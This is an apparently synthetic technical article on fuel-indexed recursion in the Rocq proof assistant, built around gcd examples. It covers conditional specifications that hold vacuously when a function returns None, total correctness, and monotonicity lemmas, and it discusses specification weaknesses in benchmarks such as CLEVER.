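# Fuel-Indexed Recursion in Rocq and Theorems That Hold Only When the Function Returns Some

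## Why Rocq functions take a fuel argument

Fuel-indexed recursion is a way to write recursive functions in Rocq, a proof assistant called Coq until version 9.0. Rocq mechanically checks every step of a proof, and it includes a functional programming language, so programmers can write functions and prove facts about them in the same file. Rocq accepts a recursive function only if it can verify that the function terminates. When it can't, programmers often add an argument called the fuel, a natural number that decreases by one at each recursive call. If the fuel reaches zero before the computation finishes, the function returns None, meaning "no answer". Theorems about such functions usually state that if the function returns an answer, the answer is correct, so how useful they are depends on when the function returns an answer.

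### The termination check

In Rocq, the statement of a theorem is a type, and a proof of the theorem is a program of that type. This idea is usually called the Curry-Howard isomorphism, and lecture notes from Northeastern University trace its first use in a theorem prover to AUTOMATH, which N. G. de Bruijn created in 1968. For example, a function that takes any number n and returns a proof that n + 0 = n is a proof of the equation for all n.

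An endless loop is a nuisance in most languages. Here it would be a proof. The textbook chapter Software Foundations' *ImpCEvalFun* has a one-line example:

```
Fixpoint loop_false (n : nat) : False := loop_false n.
```

`Fixpoint` introduces a recursive definition, `nat` is the type of natural numbers, and `False` is a proposition that has no proof. The types in this line match because the function is supposed to return a proof of `False` and its body calls a function with that same return type. If Rocq accepted the line, `loop_false 0` would be a proof of `False`, from which every other statement follows. Adam Chlipala's textbook chapter *Library Cpdt.GeneralRec* warns that one infinite loop would be enough to prove any theorem.

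Rocq applies a test called the guard condition to every recursive definition. The condition requires that, for one particular argument, every recursive call receives a structural part of the value the function itself received. For example, Rocq represents a natural number as either 0 or `S n'`, the successor of a smaller number `n'`, so 3 is `S (S (S 0))` and contains 2. A list contains its tail in the same way. Such values are finite, so a function that always calls itself on a part of its input must terminate.

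The test looks at the form of the definition and does no arithmetic. Coq's *Well-founded Recursion using Equations*, a tutorial for a Rocq plugin, describes it as practical but incomplete, because some functions that provably terminate still fail it. Merge sort fails because it calls itself on the two halves of a list, which are shorter than the list but not literally pieces of it. Rocq reports that the recursive call has the argument `fst (split ls)` "instead of a subterm" of `ls`.

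### Euclid's algorithm

The usual example of a rejected function is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Leroy, in *Well-founded recursion done right*, starts from a definition like this one:

```
From Stdlib Require Import Arith.

Fail Fixpoint gcd (a b : nat) : nat :=
  if Nat.eq_dec b 0 then a
  else gcd b (a mod b).
```

`Nat.eq_dec b 0` decides whether b is 0, `a mod b` is the remainder of a divided by b, and `Fail` tells Rocq to expect an error. The algorithm terminates because the remainder is always smaller than b, so the second argument decreases at each call until it reaches 0. But that is a fact about division, and the definition itself does not show that `a mod b` is a part of b. *Well-founded recursion in Rocq* (Pennings, 2025) reports the error that such a definition produces: "Cannot guess decreasing argument of fix."

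Rocq rejects this version of gcd because of how it is written. Pennings notes that Rocq accepts the function if the programmer splits b into the cases 0 and `S b'` and writes the recursive call as `gcd (S b') (a mod (S b'))`. Rocq's own file of natural-number operations contains a similar gcd, with no fuel and no termination proof. The checker accepts it because of how the same file defines the remainder. For a divisor of 0, the remainder is a. For a divisor `S b'`, it is b' minus some number, and the library's subtraction always returns its first argument or a structural part of it. Once the programmer has written `S b'`, only the second case applies, so the checker can tell that the remainder is structurally smaller than `S b'`. If the call uses b instead, the checker must also allow for a divisor of 0, where the remainder is a, which is not a structural part of b.

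So the Coq tutorial goes too far in claiming that no syntactic guard could ever accept gcd. Its termination argument also needs repair, because it relies on the sum of the two arguments falling at every call. On (18, 48), the first call swaps the arguments to (48, 18), which leaves the sum unchanged. The second argument does fall at every call. Euclid's algorithm is still a good example, since it is short and most terminating functions that fail the check can't be rewritten to pass it the way gcd can.

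### Adding the fuel

The fuelled version must be able to return no result, so it uses Rocq's `option` type. A value of type `option nat` is either `None` or `Some y` for a natural number y, and code that receives one has to check which it is before using the number.

```
Fixpoint gcd_f (n a b : nat) : option nat :=
  match n with
  | 0 => None
  | S n' =>
      if Nat.eq_dec b 0 then Some a
      else gcd_f n' b (a mod b)
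  end.
```

The body is the rejected definition with a counter around it. Rocq accepts it at once, because n' is a part of `S n'`; what happens to a and b no longer matters to the check. On the inputs 48 and 18 with fuel 4 the calls run as follows:

```
gcd_f 4 48 18
= gcd_f 3 18 12
= gcd_f 2 12 6
= gcd_f 1 6 0
= Some 6
```

With one unit less, the same computation fails at its last step:

```
gcd_f 3 48 18
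= gcd_f 2 18 12
= gcd_f 1 12 6
= gcd_f 0 6 0
= None
```

The final call already has the answer, 6, among its arguments. The definition looks at the fuel first, however, and returns `None`.

A function with a fuel argument can signal that it ran out of fuel without using the option type. Letouzey, in *Library Coq.ZArith.Zgcd_alt*, keeps an older gcd for integers that also runs Euclid's algorithm with a fuel argument, but it returns a plain integer and gives 1 when the fuel runs out. On 18 and 48 with fuel 3, it returns 1 instead of 6, and this result is indistinguishable from the correct answer for two numbers with no common factor. Letouzey proves separately that the wrapper, the top-level function that chooses the fuel, always chooses enough, so callers of the wrapper never get this incorrect 1. If the function returned `None` when it ran out of fuel, the result itself would distinguish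 the two cases.

Nowak and Rusu (2023) give the general form of this technique. F is the body of the intended function, and it takes as an argument the function to use for recursive calls. The fuelled function returns `None` at fuel 0. At fuel `S n'`, it runs F, using the fuelled function at fuel `n'` for the recursive calls. `gcd_f` ends with its recursive call, so it returns that call's result unchanged. Merge sort has to combine two results. It can merge the two halves only if both recursive calls return `Some`, and otherwise it must return `None`, so a single call that runs out of fuel deep in the recursion makes the whole result `None`.

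### What fuel counts

Fuel limits how deep the recursion goes. *Step-Indexed Evaluator* (2019), a set of study notes on the Software Foundations evaluator, compares it to depth-limited search, which explores a tree only down to a fixed level. For `gcd_f`, which makes at most one recursive call each time, the depth equals the number of calls. Merge sort passes the same n' to the recursive calls on both halves, so fuel 4 is enough to sort a list of eight elements (the lengths go 8, 4, 2, 1), even though the function makes fifteen calls.

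Fuel also differs from running time. The library computes `a mod b` by counting down from a, one step at a time, so the first remainder in the trace above takes 48 steps inside the division function, though `gcd_f` uses only one unit of fuel for it.

### Why programmers choose it

The immediate benefit of a fuel argument is that the definition needs no termination proof. Rocq's `Function` command also accepts recursion that fails the guard condition, but according to the Rocq reference manual, the user must prove that every recursive call decreases by some stated measure or ordering. (The manual now classes the command as legacy and recommends the Equations plugin, which requires the same kind of proof but tries to find it automatically.) Fuel saves little work for gcd, where the only thing to prove is that `a mod b` is less than b when b is not 0, and a library lemma proves it. It saves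 more for merge sort, which *Library Cpdt.GeneralRec* defines only after proving that comparing lists by length allows no infinite descent and that `split` returns two shorter lists.

Fuelled functions also compute inside Rocq. The command `Compute gcd_f 4 48 18` prints `Some 6`, and a proof can use that evaluation as a step. Functions that carry a termination proof do not always compute, because evaluation may have to unfold the proof, and Rocq hides the contents of any proof that ends with the keyword `Qed`. In Pennings's tutorial, the `Function` version of gcd evaluates to 6 on a test input, but not if `Qed` replaces the keyword that leaves the proof visible. Pennings did not have this problem with Equations, so fuel has this advantage over only some of the alternatives.

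The case for fuel is strongest for programs that may run forever, since they have no termination proof. The example in Nowak and Rusu is a `while` loop that measures the length of a linked list in memory. If the last element points back to an earlier one, the loop never ends, and Rocq rightly rejects the direct definition. Rocq accepts a version with fuel, which is defined for every list and returns `None` on circular ones for any amount of fuel. Interpreters have the same problem because the programs they run may loop forever, and the Software Foundations chapter uses fuel, which it calls "gas", for this purpose.

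The main alternative to fuel is to make the function recurse on a proof that its argument cannot keep decreasing forever. Leroy gives gcd an extra argument, a proof that every descending chain of numbers from b is finite, and each recursive call receives part of that proof. Rocq accepts this as structural recursion and removes the proof when it translates the function into OCaml code.

Nowak and Rusu call the fuel strategy "somewhat ad-hoc" because someone has to supply enough fuel that the function does not stop too early. The person who calls the function, rather than the person who defines it, now has to think about termination, and Rocq's checker does not enforce this.

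### Partial and total correctness

A program is partially correct if every answer it gives is right. It is totally correct if it also gives an answer on every input it is meant to handle. The distinction long predates Rocq, and fuel makes it visible in how theorems are stated.

A result y is right for the gcd of a and b if y divides both a and b, and every number that divides both also divides y. Pennings writes this as `is_gcd a b y`. Partial correctness of `gcd_f` is then the following theorem.

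```
Theorem gcd_f_correct : forall n a b y,
  gcd_f n a b = Some y -> is_gcd a b y.
```

A theorem that holds only when the function returns Some is a conditional specification of the form "if f n x = Some y, then R x y", where f is the fuelled function, n the fuel, x the input, and R the relation between an input and a correct answer for it.

The proof is by induction on n. At fuel 0, the hypothesis becomes `None = Some y`, which is impossible, so there is nothing to prove. At fuel `S n'`, if b is 0, then y is a, which is the greatest common divisor of a and 0. If b is not 0, the recursive call returned `Some y`, so by the induction hypothesis y is the greatest common divisor of b and `a mod b`. These two numbers have the same common divisors as a and b, so y is also the greatest common divisor of a and b. Euclid's algorithm terminates because `a mod b` is smaller than b, but the proof never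 uses this fact.

Total correctness would have to use it:

```
Theorem gcd_f_total : forall a b, exists n y,
  gcd_f n a b = Some y /\ is_gcd a b y.
```

Nowak and Rusu want a programmer to write the program first, then prove partial correctness with rules about what holds before and after each command, and later prove termination as a separate theorem. In their setting, a loop terminates exactly when some finite amount of fuel makes it return a result. Separating the proofs is convenient, and it is unavoidable for a program that may loop forever, but it allows a developer to prove partial correctness and never start on termination. At fuel 4, `gcd_f_correct` establishes that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, but at fuel 3 its hypothesis is `None = Some y`, which is false, so the theorem establishes nothing about any number.

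## Why a function that always returns None satisfies every conditional theorem

If a function returns `None` on every input, every conditional specification of it is true, because the condition that it returns `Some` is never met. `gcd_f_correct` is true of 48 and 18 at fuel 3 for the same reason. R can be any relation, including one that no answer satisfies.

### The proof

The simplest such function ignores both its fuel and its input.

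```
Definition never (n x : nat) : option nat := None.

Theorem never_correct :
  forall (R : nat -> nat -> Prop) (n x y : nat),
  never n x = Some y -> R x y.
Proof.
  intros R n x y H.
  unfold never in H.
  discriminate H.
Qed.
```

The `intros` line takes an arbitrary relation R, three arbitrary numbers, and the hypothesis H that `never n x = Some y`, which leaves `R x y` to prove. The `unfold` line replaces `never n x` by its definition, so H becomes `None = Some y`. The `discriminate` line finishes the proof because H is impossible. It relies on a function that maps `None` to `True` and every `Some` to `False`. If `None` and `Some y` were equal, this function would give the same result for both, so `True` and `False` would be equal. `True` has a proof, so `False` would have one, and anything follows from `False`.

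The proof never uses R. The theorem therefore holds when R means "y is twice x" and also when R means "y is not twice x". It even holds when R is false for every x and y:

```
Corollary never_false : forall n x y,
  never n x = Some y -> False.
Proof. exact (never_correct (fun _ _ => False)). Qed.
```

Rocq remains consistent despite this corollary, because nobody can supply the hypothesis needed to extract the proof of `False`. The corollary only states that no call to `never` returns `Some`. Conversely, if a function satisfies the conditional specification with R = False, it must always return `None`, since any `Some y` would give a proof of `False`. So the functions that satisfy every conditional specification are exactly the ones that always return `None`.

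A theorem that is true because its hypothesis never holds is called vacuous. An ordinary mistake with fuel can make an otherwise useful function behave like `never` on some or all inputs.

### Wrappers and calls that leave no fuel

Suppose a programmer writes a wrapper for `gcd_f` and passes it zero fuel.

```
Definition gcd_zero (a b : nat) : option nat := gcd_f 0 a b.

Theorem gcd_zero_correct : forall a b y,
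  gcd_zero a b = Some y -> is_gcd a b y.
Proof.
  intros a b y H.
  exact (gcd_f_correct 0 a b y H).
Qed.
```

The wrapper always returns `None`, yet its theorem looks the same as a correctness theorem for a working gcd function. The proof would look the same too, because `gcd_f_correct` holds for every amount of fuel and the programmer could replace both zeros with 10 or a million without changing the proof.

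A subtler wrapper passes b as the fuel. This is one unit too few to guarantee an answer, since the second argument falls at every call and b + 1 units are always enough. The wrapper returns `None` when b is 0 or 1, when b is 2 and a is odd, and when b is 3 and a leaves remainder 2. It returns the right answer on all other pairs, because Euclid's algorithm usually needs far fewer than b + 1 calls. The conditional theorem also holds for this wrapper, even though it returns `None` on the easiest inputs.

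Fuel can also disappear inside the recursion. Suppose the programmer wants fuel to reflect running time. Since the library computes `a mod b` by counting down from a, the programmer charges a extra units for each remainder:

```
Fixpoint gcd_g (n a b : nat) : option nat :=
  match n with
  | 0 => None
  | S n' =>
      if Nat.eq_dec b 0 then Some a
      else gcd_g (n' - a) b (a mod b)
  end.
```

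Rocq accepts `n' - a` as the fuel of the recursive call because the library's subtraction returns n' or a subterm of it. It would reject a literal 0, which is not a subterm of `S n'`. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0, so if a wrapper starts `gcd_g` with fuel a, the recursive call gets no fuel and the wrapper returns `None` whenever b is not 0. For 48 and 18, fuel 48 gives `None`, and the function needs 82 units to return `Some 6`. If the recursive call used `n' - n'` instead, no starting amount would be enough for any nonzero b.

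The conditional theorem for `gcd_g` is still true. Its proof follows the one for `gcd_f`, except that it needs an induction hypothesis for all smaller amounts of fuel, since the fuel can fall by more than one.

### A fixed amount of fuel

Many wrappers pass a constant that looks generous. With fuel 10, `gcd_f` returns the right answer for every pair in which b is at most a and a is below 144. On (144, 89) it returns `None`, because the computation needs eleven calls:

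```
(144, 89)  (89, 55)  (55, 34)  (34, 21)  (21, 13)  (13, 8)
(8, 5)     (5, 3)    (3, 2)    (2, 1)    (1, 0)
```

To see why no smaller a fails, work backwards from the last call. Each call turns (a, b) into (b, r), where r is the remainder. If b is less than a, then a is at least b + r. The first argument of each call is therefore at least the sum of the first arguments of the next two calls. The smallest pair that needs two calls and has b less than a is (2, 1), and the smallest that needs three is (3, 2). The smallest possible first arguments for longer computations are then 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55, 89 and 144, so a computation of eleven calls needs an a of at least 144. (If b equals a, two calls are enough.)

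The condition that b is at most a cannot be dropped. On (55, 89), the first call only swaps the arguments and the remaining computation needs ten more calls, so fuel 10 is not enough even though both numbers are below 144.

Tests could easily miss this, because among the 10,585 pairs with b at most a and a at most 144, fuel 10 fails only on (144, 89). Testing larger numbers may not expose the problem either, since (1000, 500) needs only two calls. The conditional theorem for the wrapper is true and, unlike the one for `gcd_zero`, covers thousands of real answers. But for (144, 89) it establishes no more than `never_correct` does, and that may be the input a particular user needs.

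A conditional theorem can be vacuously true even when the function has no fuel argument. Lean, a proof assistant similar to Rocq, automatically generates conditional theorems for a class of functions that may not terminate. In the forum thread *reasoning about the outcome of `partial_fixpoint`*, started by Protzenko (2025), Son Ho gives the example of a function that examines coin flips at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on until it finds heads. The theorem is that if the function returns a position, the coin at that position shows heads. If heads appear only at odd positions, the function never finds one, and the theorem is still true. The same proof would work if the programmer had meant to examine every position but wrote a step of 2 instead of 1.

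### Which statements an empty function fails

The remedy is a statement that `None` cannot satisfy. For a given fuel n and input x, total correctness is

```
exists y, f n x = Some y /\ R x y
```

To prove it, a developer has to produce a y and show that the function returns it. No such y exists for `never` on any x, or for `gcd_f` with fuel 10 on (144, 89). The proof has to use the same fuel as the wrapper. `gcd_f_total` from the previous section is true of `gcd_f`, but it lets the fuel depend on the input, so a wrapper that always passes 10 still returns `None` on (144, 89).

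A similar statement is worthless:

```
exists r, f n x = r
```

Here r can be any result, including `None`. The statement is true of every function in Rocq, since `f n x` itself can serve as r.

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this form in its Lean specifications for 161 programming problems, which test whether language models can produce verified code. The specifications require that there is a result that the implementation returns and that satisfies the problem's conditions, and a comment labels this part "program termination". *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the benchmark to imperative programs, points out that the existential part is unnecessary. Ordinary Lean functions always terminate, so anyone can prove that a result exists by giving the function's own value.

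For most of the benchmark this does no harm. If a function returns a plain number or Boolean, the existential part drops out and the remaining claim is that the returned value meets the conditions, which is total correctness. The form becomes risky when the function returns an option, because everything then depends on how the conditions treat `None`. If they accept it, the result is the conditional specification in a longer form:

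```
exists r, f n x = r /\
  match r with
  | Some y => R x y
  | None => True
  end
```

The function `never`, which always returns `None`, satisfies the conditional theorem for every R. But `None` can be a legitimate answer. In one CLEVER problem, Thakur and colleagues use an option type because the function should return either a binary string or `None`, depending on whether the input is valid. A useful specification for such a function must state which inputs should produce `None`.

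Another form reverses the conditional: if y is a correct answer for x, then f returns `Some y`. This rules out `never` wherever a correct answer exists but allows `None` where there isn't one, which suits functions that search for something that may not exist. The table compares the four forms.

| Statement, for all x and y | Always returns `None` | `gcd_f` with fuel 10 |
|---|---|---|
| `f n x = Some y -> R x y` | true for every R | true |
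| `exists y, f n x = Some y /\ R x y` | false | false at (144, 89) |
| `exists r, f n x = r` | true | true |
| `R x y -> f n x = Some y` | false if any input has a correct answer | false at (144, 89) |

In the last column, R is `is_gcd` and x is the pair of numbers.

### Returning a default value instead

The older integer gcd in Rocq's library, described in the previous section, returns 1 when its fuel runs out. A version of `gcd_f` in the same style, called `gcd_d` here, returns a plain number, so its correctness theorem has no hypothesis about `Some`:

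```
forall a b, is_gcd a b (gcd_d 10 a b)
```

This theorem is false, and (288, 178) is a counterexample. It needs eleven calls, and the function returns the default, 1, although the greatest common divisor is 2. Halving both numbers gives (144, 89), which also needs eleven calls but is not a counterexample, because its greatest common divisor is 1.

A developer would find the problem in the base case of the induction on the fuel. At fuel 0, where there was nothing to prove for `gcd_f`, the developer would have to prove that 1 is the greatest common divisor of two arbitrary numbers. This can't be proved, so the developer would have to assume that the fuel is sufficient and then show that the wrapper satisfies that assumption.

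In a more realistic case from CLEVER, the problem is to find a number at which a given polynomial is within a millionth of zero. Thakur and colleagues sketch a solution based on Newton's method, which repeatedly improves a guess using the polynomial's slope. Their function starts from 1 with a million units of fuel and returns its current guess if the fuel runs out. On x³ − 2x + 2, which has a root near −1.77, Newton's method alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The published code omits the exponents when it computes the slope, so it alternates between 2 and −1 instead, where the polynomial equals 6 and 3. Either way, the function returns a wrong answer after a million steps, and the required theorem is false. If the function returned `None` when the fuel ran out, a conditional theorem would not apply to this polynomial.

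A default value reveals that a function ran out of fuel only if the specification rejects that value. Thakur and colleagues give an example from FVAPPS, an earlier benchmark with specifications written by a language model. The task is to find the minimum cost of winning every vote in an election. The theorems require the cost to be at least 0 and at most the sum of all the prices, and to be 0 in a few special cases. A function that always returns 0 satisfies all of them, so a fuelled function with 0 as its default could run out of fuel on every input and still pass.

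As with the library's gcd, a caller can't tell a default value from a real answer, so Software Foundations changes its evaluator to return an option. An option makes it easier to prove a weak theorem by accident, but a developer can avoid this by also proving total correctness for the wrapper.

### When None has two meanings

An option represents every kind of failure as `None`. The following function looks for a number whose square is x, counting upwards from y.

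```
Fixpoint root_f (n y x : nat) : option nat :=
  match n with
  | 0 => None
  | S n' =>
      if Nat.eqb (y * y) x then Some y
      else if Nat.ltb x (y * y) then None
      else root_f n' (S y) x
  end.
```

`Nat.eqb` tests whether two numbers are equal, and `Nat.ltb` tests whether the first is less than the second. With fuel 10 and a starting value of 0, the function returns `None` for 50 when it reaches 8, whose square is 64, because 50 has no whole-number square root. It also returns `None` for 144, because it runs out of fuel after trying 0 to 9 and never reaches 12. The conditional theorem, that any y the function returns satisfies y × y = x, is true in both cases because the function returns no y.

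A caller who reads `None` as "x is not a perfect square" would be right about 50 and wrong about 144. To justify that reading, a developer would have to prove separately that `None` implies no root exists, which is false with fuel 10. The conditional theorem covers only `Some`, so it can't justify any conclusion drawn from `None`.

An evaluator might return `None` both for a real error, such as division by zero, and for lack of fuel. A caller who sees only `None` can't tell whether to try again with more fuel, which may help if the evaluator ran out but never fixes a real error. Some developments therefore use a result type with a separate case for running out. The evaluator in Plutus' *Algorithmic.Evaluation* returns either a proof that it reached a final value or a result saying that it ran out of gas. In the thread started by Protzenko, Ho describes a type with separate cases for success,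 failure and divergence. Separate cases prevent callers from misreading the outcome, but a function that always returns "out of fuel" still satisfies every theorem about its successful results.

### The case for conditional theorems

A conditional theorem rules out wrong answers, which is often what users need most. A compiler that stops with an error delays a programmer, but one that silently produces incorrect machine code may cause damage before anyone notices. In *Module Iteration*, a file from the verified C compiler CompCert, the theorem about a bounded loop is conditional, and compiler passes that receive `None` either stop or skip an optimisation. A program that may run forever is not totally correct on every input, so its developer has to use a conditional theorem or restrict the inputs.

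Conditional theorems also catch real bugs. The root-finding code in CLEVER stops when the polynomial's value is at most a millionth, without taking the absolute value. On x − 5 it stops at its first guess, 1, where the value is −4. If the function returned an option, it would return `Some 1` here, and the conditional theorem would be false. Changing the fuel would not hide the mistake, because the function returns a wrong answer instead of `None`.

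This defence assumes that the caller treats `None` as a refusal and that refusing is safe. Suppose a filter blocks a message when a fuelled search returns `Some` forbidden pattern, and lets the message through when the search returns `None`. The conditional theorem guarantees that every blocked message contains a forbidden pattern. But an attacker can send a message long enough to exhaust the fuel, and the filter will let it through whatever it contains.

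## What a monotonicity lemma proves and what it leaves open

A monotonicity lemma states that adding fuel never changes an answer. If `f n x` is `Some y` and m is at least n, then `f m x` is also `Some y`. CompCert's `iter_monot` and Software Foundations' `ceval_step_more` are lemmas of this kind. Monotonicity rules out a function that returns one acceptable answer at fuel 5 and a different acceptable answer at fuel 6. A conditional specification would allow this because it constrains the result at each amount of fuel separately.

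### The proof for gcd_f

```
Lemma gcd_f_mono : forall n m a b y,
  gcd_f n a b = Some y -> n <= m -> gcd_f m a b = Some y.
Proof.
  induction n as [| n' IH]; intros m a b y H Hle.
  - simpl in H. discriminate H.
  - destruct m as [| m'].
    + inversion Hle.
    + simpl in H |- *.
      destruct (Nat.eq_dec b 0).
      * exact H.
      * exact (IH m' b (a mod b) y H (le_S_n _ _ Hle)).
Qed.
```

At fuel 0 the hypothesis is `None = Some y`, which is impossible. At fuel `S n'`, m cannot be 0, so it is `S m'` for some m' that is at least n'. If b is 0, both calls return `Some a`. Otherwise, both call themselves on b and `a mod b`, with fuel n' and m' respectively, and the induction hypothesis covers these two calls.

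The last line applies the induction hypothesis to b and `a mod b` rather than to the original a and b. This works only because the script starts the induction before introducing a and b, which keeps the hypothesis general. If the script had first fixed them at 48 and 18, the proof at fuel 4 would require a fact about `gcd_f 3 18 12`, but the hypothesis would cover only `gcd_f 3 48 18`, which is `None`. The larger amount m must also stay general because it decreases along with n.

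### One answer for all amounts of fuel

Suppose `gcd_f` returns `Some y` with fuel n and `Some z` with fuel m on the same two numbers. Let k be the larger of n and m. By the lemma, `gcd_f k a b` equals both `Some y` and `Some z`, so y and z are the same number. It therefore makes sense to talk about the function's result without mentioning fuel:

```
Definition gcd_returns (a b y : nat) : Prop :=
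  exists n, gcd_f n a b = Some y.
```

For any a and b, at most one y satisfies this definition. The lemma does not show that there is at least one.

For gcd, agreement also follows from `gcd_f_correct`, since two numbers have only one greatest common divisor. Monotonicity adds more when the specification accepts several answers. If the specification only required y to divide both a and b, then 1, 2, 3 and 6 would all be acceptable for 48 and 18, and the conditional theorem would not prevent the function from returning different ones for different amounts of fuel.

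### Why the empty function passes

The function `never`, which returns `None` on every input, is monotone because the lemma's hypothesis, `never n x = Some y`, is always false. Monotonicity and the conditional specification both assume that the function returned `Some`, so proving both does not rule out a function that always returns `None`.

Nor does the lemma help a wrapper that passes too little fuel. `gcd_f` is monotone, yet `gcd_zero` never returns an answer.

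*Mechanizing Choreographic Programs and Hoare Logic with State Transformers* (Böhler, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) proves this pair of theorems in Lean. It defines a language in which a single program describes the messages between several computers, and a fuelled interpreter for that language. It proves that the program can reach any final state the interpreter returns, and that a result with n units of fuel stays the same with n + 1. Applying the second theorem repeatedly gives the lemma for any larger amount. An interpreter that always returned `None` would satisfy both theorems. The paper's interpreter does return answers, since it runs all the paper's example programs, but the section on the interpreter does not prove that every terminating program gets an answer with some amount of fuel.

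### What the lemma is good for

Monotonicity means that if one amount of fuel is enough, every larger amount is too. Evaluating `gcd_f 4 48 18` shows that 4 units are enough for this pair, so by the lemma 5 or 1,000 units are also enough. A caller who does not know how much fuel to supply can try 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If any amount works, the next power of two works as well, so doubling eventually reaches an amount that works.

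Monotonicity also means that a proof does not need the exact amount of fuel. *Auto formalisation of Goedel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (2026) uses a recursion that builds up a history of earlier values, but has no tight bound on how far the recursion must run to evaluate one of the development's main functions. The development runs the recursion with surplus fuel and proves "stability lemmas", which state that further steps leave a recorded value unchanged.

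The lemma is also useful when one computation follows another. The function below finds the greatest common divisor of three numbers and gives both steps the same fuel:

```
Definition gcd3_f (n a b c : nat) : option nat :=
  match gcd_f n a b with
  | Some d => gcd_f n d c
  | None => None
  end.
```

On 48, 18 and 10, the first step needs 4 units of fuel to return 6, and the second needs 5 to find that the greatest common divisor of 6 and 10 is 2. `gcd3_f` has to use the same amount for both steps. By monotonicity, the first step also returns 6 with 5 units, so 5 units are enough for the whole computation. In general, the larger of the two amounts is enough, and their sum is unnecessary because the first step does not use up fuel that the second needs.

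*SymFC* (2026), a Rocq development about symbolic execution (running a program on unknown inputs to explore its possible paths), combines two amounts of fuel in the same way. The ordinary run returns its value at every amount from h upwards, and a symbolic run exists at every amount from h' upwards, so the proof can compare the two runs at any amount at or above the larger of h and h'. A separate totality condition, which monotonicity could not replace, ensures that the symbolic run exists.

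### A fallback that breaks monotonicity

Most fuelled functions return `None` when a recursive call does. The lemma can fail if a function catches that `None` and returns something else:

```
Fixpoint gcd_c (n a b : nat) : option nat :=
  match n with
  | 0 => None
  | S n' =>
      if Nat.eq_dec b 0 then Some a
      else match gcd_c n' b (a mod b) with
           | Some y => Some y
           | None => Some 1
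           end
  end.
```

On 48 and 18, the answer depends on the fuel:

```
gcd_c 0 48 18 = None
gcd_c 3 48 18 = Some 1
gcd_c 4 48 18 = Some 6
```

With fuel 3, the innermost call has no fuel left and returns `None`. The call above it replaces that `None` with `Some 1`, and the remaining calls pass the 1 back as if it were an ordinary result. With fuel 4, the innermost call returns 6.

The conditional theorem for `is_gcd` would catch this bug, because 1 is not the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18. A weaker theorem that only requires y to divide both numbers would miss it, because `gcd_c` satisfies that specification at every amount of fuel. In that case, the failed monotonicity proof exposes the problem.

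An interpreter for a language with exceptions can contain the same mistake. If it returns `None` both for an exception and for lack of fuel, its rule for `try` will run the exception handler whenever the fuel runs out inside the block. With more fuel, the block may finish normally and give a different answer. With a three-way result, the rule can catch exceptions and pass "out of fuel" on unchanged.

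### Chlipala's computation type

A developer normally defines a fuelled function first and proves monotonicity later, if at all. Chlipala, in *Library Cpdt.GeneralRec*, puts the proof into the type. With slightly different names, the definition is:

```
Definition computation (A : Type) :=
  { f : nat -> option A |
    forall n m y, f n = Some y -> n <= m -> f m = Some y }.
```

A value of type `computation A` pairs a function from an amount of fuel to an optional result with a proof that the function is monotone. For example, pairing `fun n => gcd_f n 48 18` with `gcd_f_mono` for 48 and 18 gives a `computation nat`. `gcd_c` has no such proof, so it cannot be packaged this way. `never` can be, and Chlipala includes the computation that always returns `None`, which he calls `Bottom`, to represent an infinite loop.

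Developers build larger computations from a few operations, each with its own monotonicity proof. `Return v` gives `Some v` at every amount of fuel, including 0, so it is monotone. `Bind` runs one computation and passes its result to a second, with the same fuel for both, as `gcd3_f` does. If `Bind` returns `Some w` with fuel n, then both parts returned `Some` with fuel n. Because the parts are monotone, each returns the same value with more fuel, so `Bind` does too. Conversely, if the parts return answers at different amounts of fuel, the larger amount is enough for `Bind`, as in Chlipala's theorem `run_Bind`.

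Recursive definitions need an extra condition to be monotone. The operator `Fix` takes the body of a function, with a parameter in place of the recursive calls, and adds fuel to it as described earlier. If the body returns `Some v` with one version of the recursive function, it must also return `Some v` with any second version that gives the same answers wherever the first returns `Some`, even if the second answers on more inputs. Chlipala calls this condition continuity and requires a proof of it for every use of `Fix`.

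The body of `gcd_c` fails the test. Given a recursive function that always returns `None`, the body returns `Some 1` on (48, 18). Given one that returns `Some 6` on (18, 12), the body returns `Some 6` on (48, 18), even though the second function only adds answers to the first.

The condition does not require termination. One of Chlipala's examples, `looper`, returns immediately on `true` and calls itself forever on `false`. `Fix` accepts it even though no amount of fuel is enough for `false`; one unit is enough for `true`. Merge sort can also be defined this way without a termination proof.

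The drawback is that the developer must prove continuity before the function can run at all. Nowak and Rusu reported in 2023 that such proofs were difficult in practice, and that they needed hundreds of lines just to prove the successor function continuous on the natural numbers extended with infinity. They therefore used a different condition, which took ten lines to prove for `while` loops. By 2026, in *Domain Theory Meets Interaction Trees in Rocq*, they were proving continuity by combining small general results instead of working from the definition.

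Krauss had already automated this approach for the proof assistant Isabelle in *Recursive Definitions of Monadic Functions* (2010). Constants and recursive calls are continuous, and `if` and bind preserve continuity, so a tool can check a function body built from these pieces by following its structure. Lean's `partial_fixpoint` works similarly, and the library file behind it, *Init.Internal.Order.Basic*, follows Krauss's development.

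Such a check can reject harmless code. An example function in Lean's *Partial Fixpoint Recursion* searches a list and matches on the result of its recursive call, returning `none` for `none` and adding 1 to any index it finds. More fuel could never change its answer, but Lean rejects it because of the match. Lean accepts the function if a library operation replaces the match.

### The order on partial results

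Monotonicity has a short description in terms of an order on results. `None` is below every `Some y`, and two different `Some` values are not comparable. Nowak and Rusu read "x is below y" as "x is at most as defined as y". A fuelled function is monotone if its result never moves down or sideways in this order as the fuel increases. On 48 and 18, the functions from this section behave as follows:

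| Fuel | `gcd_f` | `gcd_c` | always `None` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `None` | `None` | `None` |
| 1 | `None` | `Some 1` | `None` |
| 2 | `None` | `Some 1` | `None` |
| 3 | `None` | `Some 1` | `None` |
| 4 | `Some 6` | `Some 6` | `None` |
| 5 | `Some 6` | `Some 6` | `None` |

`gcd_c` is not monotone, because its result changes from `Some 1` to `Some 6` as fuel increases. A monotone function can change its result at most once on a given input, from `None` to a `Some` value that it then keeps. The lemma does not prove that this change ever happens.

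The results settle on a value called their limit, which is `Some 6` for `gcd_f` on this input and `None` for the function that always returns `None`. Taking the limit on every input gives a function with no fuel argument, which the versions with fuel 0, 1, 2 and so on approximate. Kleene's fixpoint theorem states that if the function's body F is continuous, the limit f satisfies f = F f and is the least defined function that does. The equation for `looper` on `false` only requires `looper false` to equal itself, so any result would satisfy it. The limit gives the least defined result, `None`.

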